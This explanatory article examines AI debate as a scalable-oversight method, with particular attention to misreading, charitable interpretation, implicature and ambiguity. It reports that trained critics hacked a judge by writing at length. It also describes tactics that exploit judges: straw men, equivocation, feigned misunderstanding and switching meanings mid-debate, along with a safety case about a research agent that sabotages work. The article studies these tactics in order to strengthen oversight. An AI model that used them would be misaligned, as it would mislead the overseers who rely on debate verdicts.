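# Misreading and charitable interpretation in AI debate

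## What is AI debate, and where does it depend on interpretation?

AI debate is a method for training and overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue over an answer before a judge, whose verdict decides their rewards. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a response to a problem with human feedback. Developers train language models partly by asking people to rate outputs and adjusting the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works until people can no longer tell good outputs from bad ones, at which point the model learns to produce outputs that merely look good. Researchers call the search for a solution to this problem *scalable oversight*.

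In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge, who may be much less capable than either agent, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. In training, one model plays both sides, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward.

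Irving and colleagues give the example of two agents, Alice and Bob, advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that a faster passport service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the two answers would not have thought about passports. The agents follow one line of objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, and the hope is that strong opponents will pick the line that matters.

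In theory, debate lets a judge settle harder questions than it could alone. Let H be a judge that takes in text and returns 1 for "accept" or 0 for "reject". Alone, the judge can settle a question q only by computing H(q). If one agent offers an argument x, the test becomes ∃x H(q, x), which means that there is some x the judge accepts. If an opponent may reply with y, the test becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is some x the judge accepts whatever the opponent replies. Each further turn adds a quantifier. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

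But H is an algorithm that turns a string of symbols into a bit, and nobody has to work out what the string means. A human judge, or a language model standing in for one, has to interpret what the debaters say. Irving and colleagues offer the result only as an analogy, and interpretation is one of the things it leaves out.

*AI safety via debate* depends in practice on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting. If the claim holds, the hope is that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither agent can improve on alone) both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Refuting a lie takes interpretation, because the opponent has to identify what the liar asserted and the judge has to agree that the opponent got it right. The rules also make a misreading more damaging. A debater need only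 expose a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, even if the opponent gave several, so one misread sentence can decide the whole debate.

### Training, use and the main variants

Debate in this sense is mainly a way to train models. Users of the finished model need never see a debate, because the agents can stop once they have stated their answers. When a misreading leads to a wrong verdict in training, it does more than mislead one person once, as it would if somebody consulted the debate for advice. The verdict rewards the model, and if the same sort of wording keeps earning that reward, the model will learn to use it habitually.

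*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also distinguishes judged debate from similarly named methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. Those methods have no judge to persuade.

Most experiments have tested debate without training the debaters. Models (or people) argue, a judge decides, and the researchers count how often the judge is right. This is a reasonable first check but only a proxy, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) acknowledged of their own results in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write solutions to mathematics problems and to criticise them, with a weaker model that stayed fixed as the judge. Debate training raised peak accuracy by about two percentage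 points over training without a critic, which closed roughly 45% of the gap to training on the true answers. It also kept the judge's verdicts accurate for longer. The researchers had to cap the length of critiques to get these results, because otherwise the critic learned to win on almost every problem by writing at length, which is a form of judge hacking.

The protocols take two main forms. In a two-answer debate, the experimenters supply two candidate answers and each debater defends one. In a proposer-critic debate, one system writes an answer and the other assesses it. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree or disagree, but the critic in the 2026 training runs earned its reward only when the judge rejected the solution. The important difference here is who words the answer. The experimenters fix the wording in advance in a two-answer debate, whereas a proposer chooses its own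 words, so the judge has to decide what the answer is as well as whether it is right. This problem is easy to miss in mathematics, where the proposer puts a final number in a box, but an answer to "Is this research plan sound?" can't be reduced to a boxed number.

Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer without an opponent. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback. Their consultant had read a story that the judge had not, and half the time had to argue for the wrong answer to a question about the story. When humans argued, judges reached 84% accuracy after debates and 74% after consultancies. With GPT-4 arguing, the researchers found no difference between the two methods.

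Consultancy is a rather easy baseline to beat because, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024, a consultant who must argue for falsehoods half the time will make any judge less accurate. When they let the consultant choose its own answer, judges believed it equally often whether its answer was right or wrong, which is a bad sign for training on such verdicts. Elasky and colleagues also let their proposer defend its own answer, and debate still did better than consultancy on three of five pairings of debater and judge. On those three, judges of debates accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most in training because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, whereas rejecting a good answer just withholds a reward.

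The newest results with human judges come from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. People were correct 41.3% of the time before reading a debate about an unfamiliar technology and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Consultancy did not improve their accuracy. Most of the AI judges did not improve comparably with debate, and in some settings debate lowered their accuracy.

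### Four places where meaning can go wrong

In an invented debate, a town council asks whether a new timetable has made its branch line more reliable. The proposer and the critic have the operator's full log, but the judge does not. The proposer says yes, because the operator cancelled 9% of trains before March and has cancelled only 2% since. It concludes that the trains run now, that the line is reliable, and that commuters on a reliable line get to work on time. The critic replies that the proposer claims every train runs and nobody is ever late, yet the operator cancelled the 7.40 on 12 May and the average delay has grown from three minutes to five. The proposer answers that it only said the operator cancels fewer trains, which is true.

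Every figure in this exchange is correct. The judge could check them all against the log and still not know who should win.

"Reliable" can mean that trains run at all or that they run on time, and the council never said which it meant. If the proposer discussed only cancellations and the critic only delays, they would agree on every fact about the line and disagree only because they use "reliable" differently, which makes it a *verbal dispute*. The verdict would depend on which sense the judge had in mind, and one debater would get a reward for guessing it. Carro and colleagues guarded against a similar problem. They worried that debaters fine-tuned to be truthful might come to share a position and express it in different words, so they required each debater to keep to one line of reasoning that fitted its side's general stance.

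In the invented debate, the proposer goes beyond cancellations to a conclusion about commuters. The fall in cancellations shows that the line is "reliable" in the sense that trains run, but the conclusion needs "reliable" to mean punctual. This is *equivocation*, which means using one expression in two senses within one argument, so that the argument seems to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example, which argues that death is happiness because death is the end of life and the end of life is happiness.

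Readers can spot the error in the argument about death and happiness because they know both meanings of "end". A judge in a debate may not know the terms being used. *AI safety via debate* contains a thought experiment in which the judge has to check a step in a proof about "free functors" and "forgetful functors" without knowing what either is. The judge can check the step by its logical form alone, provided that each term keeps its meaning from line to line. But a judge who doesn't know the terms can't tell whether their meanings have changed, and the argument about death and happiness would also pass a check of its form alone.

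The critic's restatement is inaccurate, because the proposer never said that every train runs or that nobody is late. Attributing to a speaker a claim the speaker did not make is *misreading*, whether it happens by mistake or on purpose. If the critic uses the distorted version because it is easier to refute, it is also a *straw man*. One cancelled train on 12 May refutes "every train runs" but not "two in a hundred". The critic's other figure is a fair objection, because longer delays count against the claim that commuters now get to work on time. A judge who dismisses the critic's whole turn because of the distortion will also dismiss the best objection in the debate.

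Finally, the judge has to interpret both debaters. "The trains run now" could mean every train, or trains as a rule. *Charity* means choosing, among the readings the words allow, one that makes the speaker reasonable. The charitable reading here is "as a rule", which is surely correct, since the proposer had just given the rate of cancellations. But the judge would be too charitable in reading "get to work on time" as "get to work", because the words don't allow that reading and it would excuse the proposer's equivocation.

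In a zero-sum game, this kind of generosity to one debater always disadvantages the other. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge model votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. In the trains example, six votes for the proposer would give it 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If two of those six votes had gone to the critic because the judge took "the trains run now" to mean every train, each side would have received 0.5, even with no change in what the debaters said.

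Short statements make all of this harder. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words a turn, and the 2026 training runs capped critiques at 50 to 150. *AI safety via debate* gives one good reason for brevity, the worry that a hostile system with enough room could talk a person into something dangerous. But the reader has to supply every qualification that a debater leaves out. Kenton and colleagues concede that their limits kept the critic from arguing with enough nuance and clarity.

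### What a misread transcript does to the safety case

How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the verdicts. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wanted to do a great deal. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent by debate and then has to defend four claims:

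- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
- In such an equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
- An agent with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The argument rests on three main assumptions. The first is that the debaters do not hold back strategies that would earn them high rewards. The second is that no debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can feasibly find. The third is that human judgements, or a model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques cannot yet make it a strong argument.

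Misreading threatens the assumption about human judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, so a judge who misreads in varying ways only adds noise. A judge who falls for the same kind of restatement every time is the real danger, because the debaters can learn to supply it. Reading ordinary prose well would not help the judge much. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* warns that trained debaters may steer towards an odd collection of questions on which people are mostly wrong, even if people are seldom wrong on the questions they normally meet. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that the errors left after training on human feedback will resemble the ones people do not spot.

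If the judgements are unsound, so is the claim that equilibrium play is mostly correct. Buhl and colleagues identify a second weakness in that claim. Their protocol breaks a claim into subclaims, and human judges rule only on the last ones in the chain. A debater could therefore define a term differently in different subclaims. In the train example, "reliable" might mean "runs" in one branch and "on time" in another. Each subclaim would be true, and no judge would see the two together. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency by letting a debater question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later debate, but the protocol in the sketch does not include cross-examination.

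The claim that training has reached an equilibrium could still be true if the judge misreads, but that isn't reassuring, because a model can become very good at a game with such a judge. Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration need not lead to better outcomes if the reward is bad, and here it might find the exploitable wording sooner. The assumption about unfindable flaws also still holds. A debater can easily detect a straw man of its own argument, though it is hard to convince the judge that the argument was misrepresented.

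After deployment, the developer would keep training the agent on the same reward, so the agent would keep getting reward from the same misreadings. The sketch has an extra check for finished research papers: a version of the model debates the paper n times, and the developer uses the paper only if it is judged true every time. Suppose a judge passes a false paper one time in ten. If the errors are independent, a false paper passes three debates one time in a thousand. If the judge passes it because of a sentence that it misreads in every debate, three debates are no better than one. The limit on harm then fails too, because it uses the assumed error rate to count how many bad actions the agent can get away with. Buhl and colleagues also admit that checking a paper for untrue claims may miss one whose claims are true but subtly misleading.

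## What is a charitable reading, and can opponents be expected to give one?

Whether the critic in the train debate owed the proposer a more generous reading of "the trains run now" depends on what charity is for. Philosophers of language treat charity as a condition of understanding anyone at all, while argumentation theorists, who study how people argue and how they should, treat it as a norm for critics. The reasons why someone learning an unknown language has to be charitable do very little to show that a critic should be.

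### Charity as a condition of understanding

The philosopher Neil Wilson named the principle of charity in 1959, in an article about reference. He imagined a man, Charles, who makes several statements about "Caesar", including that Caesar conquered Gaul and that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. To find out whom Charles means, Wilson proposed picking the individual who makes the most of these statements true. Julius Caesar fits best by far, and he would still fit best if Charles also said something false about him.

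W. V. O. Quine applied the idea to a translator who meets an unknown language. If the translation has people asserting a string of obvious absurdities, the translator should suspect the translation before the people. Quine thought much the same happens between neighbours. When somebody's use of "cool" or "hopefully" makes a remark nonsense, the most likely explanation is that they use the word differently.

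Donald Davidson argued that interpreters have no choice but to be charitable. An interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker holds true, but that depends on both what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), describes Davidson's example of Kurt, a German speaker who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. That is evidence that the sentence means "it is raining", but only if Kurt is usually right about the weather. If he could be wrong every time, the sentence might just as well mean that the sun is out. So the interpreter has to assume that speakers are mostly right in order to work out what their sentences mean.

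Once the interpreter understands most of the language, they can relax the assumption and discover that Kurt is wrong about something specific. Davidson argued that people can disagree about one thing only if they agree about many others. Two people who dispute whether the 7.40 train was late, for example, already agree on what a train is and how to read a clock.

Some critics thought this far too strong. In *A New Approach to Charity* (1987), Govier discusses Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett's scale of charity. At the weak end, interpreters avoid assuming in advance that people are irrational, and at the strong end they never interpret anyone as irrational. Thagard and Nisbett rejected the strong end, partly because of Hegel, who wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator who removed the contradiction would make Hegel sound more sensible but lose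 his point.

Richard Grandy proposed a rival in 1973, the *principle of humanity*. Under it, an interpreter attributes to speakers the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have in their circumstances, whether or not those beliefs are true. Suppose a passenger looks at a station clock that stopped an hour ago and says "I'm early". An interpreter trying to make the remark true would have to find some sense in which the passenger is early. Under Grandy's principle, the interpreter can accept that the passenger is wrong, because anyone looking at that clock would have made the same mistake. The difference matters when debaters have seen different evidence. A debater with an out-of-date log will say false things for good reasons, and an opponent who understands it properly will report its claim as made, even though the claim is false.

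None of this explains why the critic in the train debate should be charitable, since it shared a language with the proposer and knew what "run" means. Govier makes the general point that interpreting an argument in one's own language is a different task from translating an unknown language, and that an uncharitable reader may still understand the argument.

### Charity as a norm for critics

Michael Scriven gave the classic statement of the norm in 1976, when he advised critics to look for the best interpretation of an argument, not the worst. He gave a moral reason, that criticism should be fair, and a practical one, that an author can easily escape an attack on the worst interpretation by rewording the argument.

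Govier found at least three different instructions in this advice. *Truistic* charity is just careful reading, with attention to irony, qualifications and context, and nobody objects to it. *Strong* charity means making the argument as rational as possible, even where the wording suggests a less rational one. *Moderate* charity, which Govier defends, applies only when the wording and the context support several readings about equally. The critic should then choose the reading that gives the most plausible argument.

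Govier's examples show how far moderate charity should go. The president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that reactor waste could be "safely disposed of" in deep underground vaults. "Safely" could mean without any risk or with a small and acceptable risk, and moderate charity favours the second reading. But when a newspaper columnist in the 1980s said that two things were certain, one of them being that nuclear weapons "will not disappear", charity does not justify softening this to "not in the foreseeable future", because the columnist claimed certainty.

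Govier also thought that softening the claim could do harm, because readers might accept it on the basis of the plausible weak version and come away believing the strong one. The generous reading would protect the columnist but harm the audience. Most accounts of charity cover only the critic and the author, and leave out anyone else who may be relying on the criticism, such as the judge in AI debate.

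Another problem with strong charity is that it turns criticism into repair work. Ralph Johnson, whose own rule was "Benefit of the doubt, si; whitewash, no!", complained that a critic who follows Scriven ends up building the argument that the author should have built.

Even a critic who wants to be charitable may not know how, because a "strong" reading can mean two opposite things. Lewiński's example is "I wouldn't go out with him, because mathematicians are so boring". Jonathan Adler recommended testing the stronger statement of an argument, here that all mathematicians are boring, because bold claims face more severe tests. Others take the strongest reading to be the one the speaker can most easily defend, here that some mathematicians are boring. Under Adler's version, a critic could exaggerate a claim, refute the exaggerated claim and describe this as charity.

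Making a premise easier to defend can also weaken the argument. In "Don't trust him, he's a liar", the premise is easiest to defend if "liar" means someone who has lied once. But having lied once is a poor reason for distrust. The argument is more plausible if "liar" means a habitual liar, though that takes more evidence to establish.

Lewiński doubts that opponents owe each other charity. He imagines a student who says that the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. In strict logic, "some" means at least one, while in ordinary conversation it means more than two but not all. If only one friend got in, the claim is true in the logical sense and false in the ordinary one. An opponent who insists on the ordinary sense is being uncharitable, but Lewiński doesn't consider this unreasonable. However, the opponent may not take "some" to mean "most",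 because the word can't mean that in a normal context.

Lewiński lets a critic attack whichever reading is easiest to refute, provided it is plausible in context. The discussion is meant to test the claim, and a critic who overlooks a bad reading out of politeness may let a bad claim through. Anyone assessing the exchange from outside also faces what Lewiński calls the paradox of charity, which is that when the two sides dispute a reading, being generous to one usually means being harsh to the other. He uses context to decide who gets the benefit of the doubt. In a criminal trial or a peer review, it goes to whoever is questioning the claim, because accepting an unproven claim would have serious consequences. In a classroom, it goes to the student who made the claim.

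AI debate looks more like peer review, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one. Lewiński's standard therefore gives a critic considerable latitude in interpreting the proposer. The critic's reading in the train debate still fails that standard, because the proposer's own figure for cancellations ruled it out.

### The trouble with steelmen

A steelman goes beyond choosing among the readings that an opponent's words allow. Rob Bensinger's post *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* defines steelmanning as addressing the best form of the other person's argument, even if they never presented it. He considers it an occasionally useful skill but a poor habit in ordinary arguments. In practice, it is hard to tell whether a debater is improving an opponent's argument or changing the subject to a claim they would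 rather discuss.

Aikin and Casey (2016), in *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue*, call an inappropriately charitable reading an *iron man* and treat it as a fallacy that parallels the straw man. In both cases the critic replaces what somebody said with something else, and making the replacement kinder doesn't make it accurate. Douglas Walton and Chris Reed, whom Lewiński cites, likewise noticed that a critic who charitably supplies a missing premise may attribute to the speaker one that they would reject.

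The alternative in Bensinger's title is passing the "ideological Turing test", Bryan Caplan's name for presenting an opponent's view as persuasively as the opponent could. A critic fails this test if the proposer wouldn't recognise the restatement as its own, even if the restated argument is good.

Some writers defend steelmanning, as in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, a reply to Bensinger. The case for it is strongest when readers want to know whether a conclusion is true and don't much care who argued for it or how well. A philosopher who refutes a bad argument but ignores a good one close to it doesn't help them decide.

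A judge in AI debate also tries to determine whether the conclusion is true, but training uses the verdict to reward a particular debater for what it said. Suppose a proposer offers a sloppy proof, and the critic steelmans it by supplying the missing step and then concedes. The judge accepts a correct answer, and training reinforces the sloppy proof. If the critic instead supplies a step that turns out to be false, the proposer loses reward for an error it did not make. The critic can avoid both problems by answering what the proposer said and then presenting the better argument separately, as its own.

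### What cooperative speakers convey

Govier's own reason for moderate charity comes from Paul Grice's account of conversation, published in 1975. Under Grice's *cooperative principle*, speakers make the contribution that the shared purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. He broke this down into four maxims, which *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses as a basis for designing test questions:

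- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Because hearers assume that speakers are following the maxims, speakers can convey more than they state. Grice called this extra meaning an *implicature*. Suppose a signaller tells a colleague, "Some of Monday's trains were on time." This is literally true even if all of them were. But the signaller has seen the log, and "all" would have been just as short and more informative, so the colleague concludes that some trains were late.

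Rational Speech Act theory, which Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) explain in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, is a mathematical version of this reasoning that quantifies the inference. Suppose the colleague initially thinks it equally likely that all the trains were on time and that only some were. A literal hearer would be certain after hearing "all", but would learn nothing from "some", which is true in both cases. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker chooses each expression in proportion to the probability that this literal hearer would then give to the truth. If all the trains were on time, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores 1/2, so the speaker says "some" a third of the time. If only some were on time, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". By Bayes' rule, a colleague who hears "some" should then assign a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3), or 3/4, to there having been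 late trains.

In a debate, a critic trying to convince the judge that trains were late will use the same sentence, "Some of Monday's trains were on time", whether or not any were late. The sentence is true either way, and its implicature that some trains were late supports the critic's case. The probability that the critic says "some" is now 1 in both cases, so the judge's belief that trains were late should stay at 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. A judge who still assumes cooperation will raise it to 3/4, even though the remark carries no information.

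The proposer can reply that all of Monday's trains were on time. The main protection that debate adds to ordinary conversation is an opponent who has read the log. Whether the critic must then take responsibility for the false suggestion, or may defend its words as literally true, is a separate problem.

Real adversaries talk like this. Richard Ofshe, an expert on police coercion, testified for the defence in the West Memphis Three murder trials in 1994. The prosecutor asked how many states and how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. Ofshe replied that no state ever had. A cooperative hearer would assume that no court had either, since Ofshe would otherwise have mentioned it. When the prosecutor asked again about courts, Ofshe mentioned a case in which a court had rejected testimony that depended on his.

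Language models have trouble with implicature even when nobody is trying to mislead. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) examined models that worked towards a shared goal with different information. They failed both as speakers and as listeners, although the listeners could recover when a partner broke certain maxims. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026), a language model had to identify which maxims a speaker had violated. It flagged almost all of them, while human participants were more reluctant to flag violations. A critic with the same habit would treat ordinary remarks as evasions.

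### Scoring speakers who want opposite outcomes

If debaters don't cooperate, something other than a shared purpose has to explain why they try to make sense. In 2017, Nicholas Asher and colleagues proposed an explanation using *message exchange games*, a formal model of conversations in which the speakers' interests conflict. The speakers try to convince a third party, called the jury, rather than each other. The jury can hold them to their public commitments, which constrains what they say. These commitments include implicatures as well as literal meanings, so on this view the critic who said "some" has committed itself to "not all".

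As Zheng and colleagues present the model, the jury scores each turn by the formula

score = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × winning potential.

Coherence measures whether the turn connects to the earlier conversation, and responsiveness measures whether it connects to the turn just before. Each is 1 or −1. Consistency is normally 1, but it is 0 if the speaker contradicts an earlier commitment, and the whole turn then scores 0. Credibility runs from 0 to 1, and winning potential reflects whether the turn still leaves the speaker a way to win. A coherent, responsive and consistent turn from a speaker with credibility 0.8 scores 1.6 if winning remains possible.

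The resemblance to AI debate is obvious, but the formula is hard to use. Nobody can observe a speaker's credibility directly, and working out whether a speaker can still win would require knowing every way the conversation might go. The formula also misses important differences between answers. Ofshe admitted that he had heard no officer shout at the defendant on the tapes, and also said that the officers' questions had specified what the answers should be. Both answers were coherent, responsive and consistent, so they would score the same, even though only the second helped his side.

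Zheng and colleagues built Strategic Dialogue Assessment to deal with this. They collected 3,325 question-answer pairs from cross-examinations in the West Memphis Three, O. J. Simpson and Enron trials. Three annotators, a journalist and two linguistics students, labelled about 800 turns. For each answer, they recorded whether it helped the witness's side, hurt it, did neither or failed to address the question, and whether it violated a maxim or contradicted something the witness had said earlier.

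These labels produce two scores for every turn, a benefit and a penalty. A helpful answer has a benefit of 1 and a neutral one 0.5, while a damaging answer has a penalty of 1 and a non-answer 0.5. Violating a maxim changes these scores. A helpful answer has less benefit if it is vague or irrelevant, and a damaging admission has a smaller penalty if the witness makes it indirectly. A contradiction adds the benefit accumulated so far to the penalty, so a witness with a total benefit of 3 who makes a damaging and inconsistent admission receives a penalty of 4. A third measure tracks the running balance of benefits and penalties across the cross-examination. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

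Even under cross-examination, witnesses followed the maxims far more often than they violated them. Looking cooperative is good strategy because witnesses need the jury to believe them. A critic or judge who treated every broken maxim as a sign of bad faith, and everything else as sincere, would therefore miss most of the strategic behavior.

The researchers then gave twelve language models the same instructions as the annotators. Six were ordinary models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and each was paired with a variant that reasons at length before answering. The table shows how well the annotators agreed with each other and how well the models, on average, agreed with the annotators. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is about what chance would produce.

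| What they judged | Annotators with each other | Models with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Violations of manner | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Violations of quality | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Whether the answer helped or hurt | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Benefit per turn | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty per turn | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The high figures for violations are less impressive than they look, because violations were rare and a model could score well by seldom reporting any. The low figures are more important, because they show that the models were poor at identifying which side an answer helped, even though they could identify whether it was clear and relevant.

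Larger models did better, with agreement on benefits about 0.16 higher than for smaller ones. Reasoning variants often did worse than the ordinary versions, but the evidence for this is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. Reasoning lowered agreement on penalties by 0.10, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.18. For benefits, the running balance and the type of answer, the differences were smaller and could have been zero, and reasoning slightly improved the detection of unclear answers. In one example of how reasoning can go wrong, a model first suggested that Ofshe's admission hurt him, then noted that he had limited the damage. After going back and forth several times, it concluded that he had helped himself, confusing his attempt to limit the damage with the admission's actual effect.

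Later tests have covered newer models, but only small ones. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the same assessment on two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Before extra training, the models' agreement with humans on penalties was −0.001 and 0.047. The researchers then trained them to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Agreement on penalties rose to 0.013 and 0.062, but these increases were smaller than the variation between runs, and Qwen3-8B got worse at recognising benefits.

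On three tests of ordinary, cooperative implicature, however, the trained 14-billion-parameter model came within a percentage point of human performance. A model can apparently become good at understanding what a helpful speaker means while remaining almost useless at tracking what a hostile one has conceded. The strongest models of 2026 may be much better at both, since larger models did better in the courtroom tests, but neither study included them. The courtroom task also differs from debate in an important way, because witnesses answer questions chosen by someone else, while debaters mostly choose their own claims.

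### Should a critic in a zero-sum debate be charitable at all?

Fairness to the proposer is a weak argument for charity, because a debating model has no obvious claim to kind treatment. Scriven's practical argument is better. If the proposer can correct a misreading, a critic that uses 60 of its 100 words on something the proposer never said has wasted most of its turn. Adler's appeal to inquiry also has some force, once the critic stops inflating claims, because refuting a distorted claim doesn't help the judge decide whether the real one is right.

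Lewiński objects that a critic who holds back makes the debate a worse test of the claim. He cites Aristotle's distinction between conceding something one should not have conceded and failing to defend a position properly. If both sides try as hard as they can, a loss for the proposer reveals a weakness in the claim, but a win against a generous critic might mean only that the critic didn't challenge the claim hard enough.

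Govier's defence of moderate charity partly supports Lewiński. Govier presumes that people offer good reasons for what they believe, but says this presumption lapses for a twenty-second television advertisement, whose makers want to persuade by whatever works. A model whose only reward is the judge's verdict is in much the same position as those advertisers. If honesty wins at equilibrium, as supporters of debate hope, the presumption returns. But that hope already depends on correct reading, so nobody can use it to decide how debaters should read. Lewiński thinks most argument is both strategic and rational, and that a critic can press hard while sticking to the rules, so he would not treat all competitive argument as propaganda.

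The most defensible demand on a critic is therefore accuracy. It should attack only readings that the words and context allow, though it may choose the harshest of those. This demands less than moderate charity, but it avoids the question of what a model meant, and researchers widely doubt that language models have intentions behind what they say. Lewiński similarly recommends judging people by their public commitments, because arguers who are offered a better wording will often reply that this was what they had been trying to say all along.

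Whether critics will meet even this demand depends on how misreading affects their share of the judge's votes. Suppose a critic expects 0.4 of the votes if it restates the proposer accurately, 0.6 if it distorts the claim undetected, and 0.2 if the judge catches the distortion. If the judge catches distortions with probability q, a critic that distorts gets 0.6 − 0.4q on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is below one half. The figures are invented, but any critic trained on verdicts faces a threshold of this kind, whatever its intentions.

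Human listeners might not keep q very high. *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy* (Oswald and Lewiński, 2014) describes research suggesting that people tend to accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and that they stop checking once the effort seems greater than the issue is worth. A straw man is easy to miss because spotting it means going back to compare the restatement with the original. The proposer can point out the difference if it gets another turn, but if the critic speaks last, the judge has to notice without help.

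## How can a debater win by keeping its meaning open?

Vague wording is safer for a debater than distorting an opponent's claim, which leaves evidence in the transcript. A debater can say something that has two meanings, wait to see which one it needs, and then claim to have meant that one all along. Most of the evidence on this tactic in AI debate comes from debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019.

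### The debates of 2019

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe using human experts as stand-ins for capable models. Two people who understood a physics problem debated it in front of a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other defended a wrong answer by whatever means worked. The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that are confusing but need little calculation. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

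The earliest debates had few rules. The debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters on whatever they liked. An argument for a wrong answer must contain a flaw somewhere, so in theory the honest debater only has to keep the discussion on that flaw. Dishonest debaters prevented this by ignoring questions, or by restating the most persuasive part of their case in slightly different words, until the judge lost track of which objections anyone had answered. Even bright, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right.

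Dishonest debaters also pretended not to understand. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question. According to the researchers, this was a way to stall and take control of the discussion. But a judge can hardly punish a debater for asking what a question means, since careful readers do that too.

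The team then made the debates narrower. In each round, both debaters write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this repeats until the judge has only a small, specific claim to check. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. As a precaution, the researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

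These rules made it harder to change the subject, but they made ambiguity a bigger problem. A claim taken out of a longer argument loses the context that showed what it meant, and the 250-character limit left little room to restore it. When the honest debater attacked a claim, the dishonest one could say the claim meant something else. The judge couldn't simply rule against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters had the same limit and were ambiguous too.

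### One premise with two meanings

Barnes and colleagues reduced the trick to a simple form. A debater wants to establish Y, which is false, and argues that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two meanings. In the first sense, X is true but doesn't imply Y, and in the second, it implies Y but is false. The argument fails if X keeps the same meaning throughout. If the opponent attacks "X is true", the debater defends the first sense, and if the opponent attacks "X implies Y", the debater switches to the second.

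In one of the physics debates, the dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, and air weighs almost nothing, so letting the air out hardly changes the total displacement. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms. It displaces 900 litres both before and after the air escapes. If 100 of those litres were originally air, only 800 litres of ice were below the waterline, and once water replaces the air, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are under. The displacement of the ice alone has increased by 100 litres, but no water spills because the displacement of the whole iceberg, including the air, has stayed the same.

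The team's other example is about counting primes. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to the claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. There are three primes up to 5 (2, 3 and 5), so the debater needs two more and claims that there are two primes "between 5 and 10". That is true only if "between" includes 5 itself.

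| Reading | Is the premise true? | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "The iceberg" means the ice and the air | No, its displacement stays the same | Yes, a larger total would raise the water |
| "The iceberg" means the ice alone | Yes, more ice is under water | No, the total has not changed |
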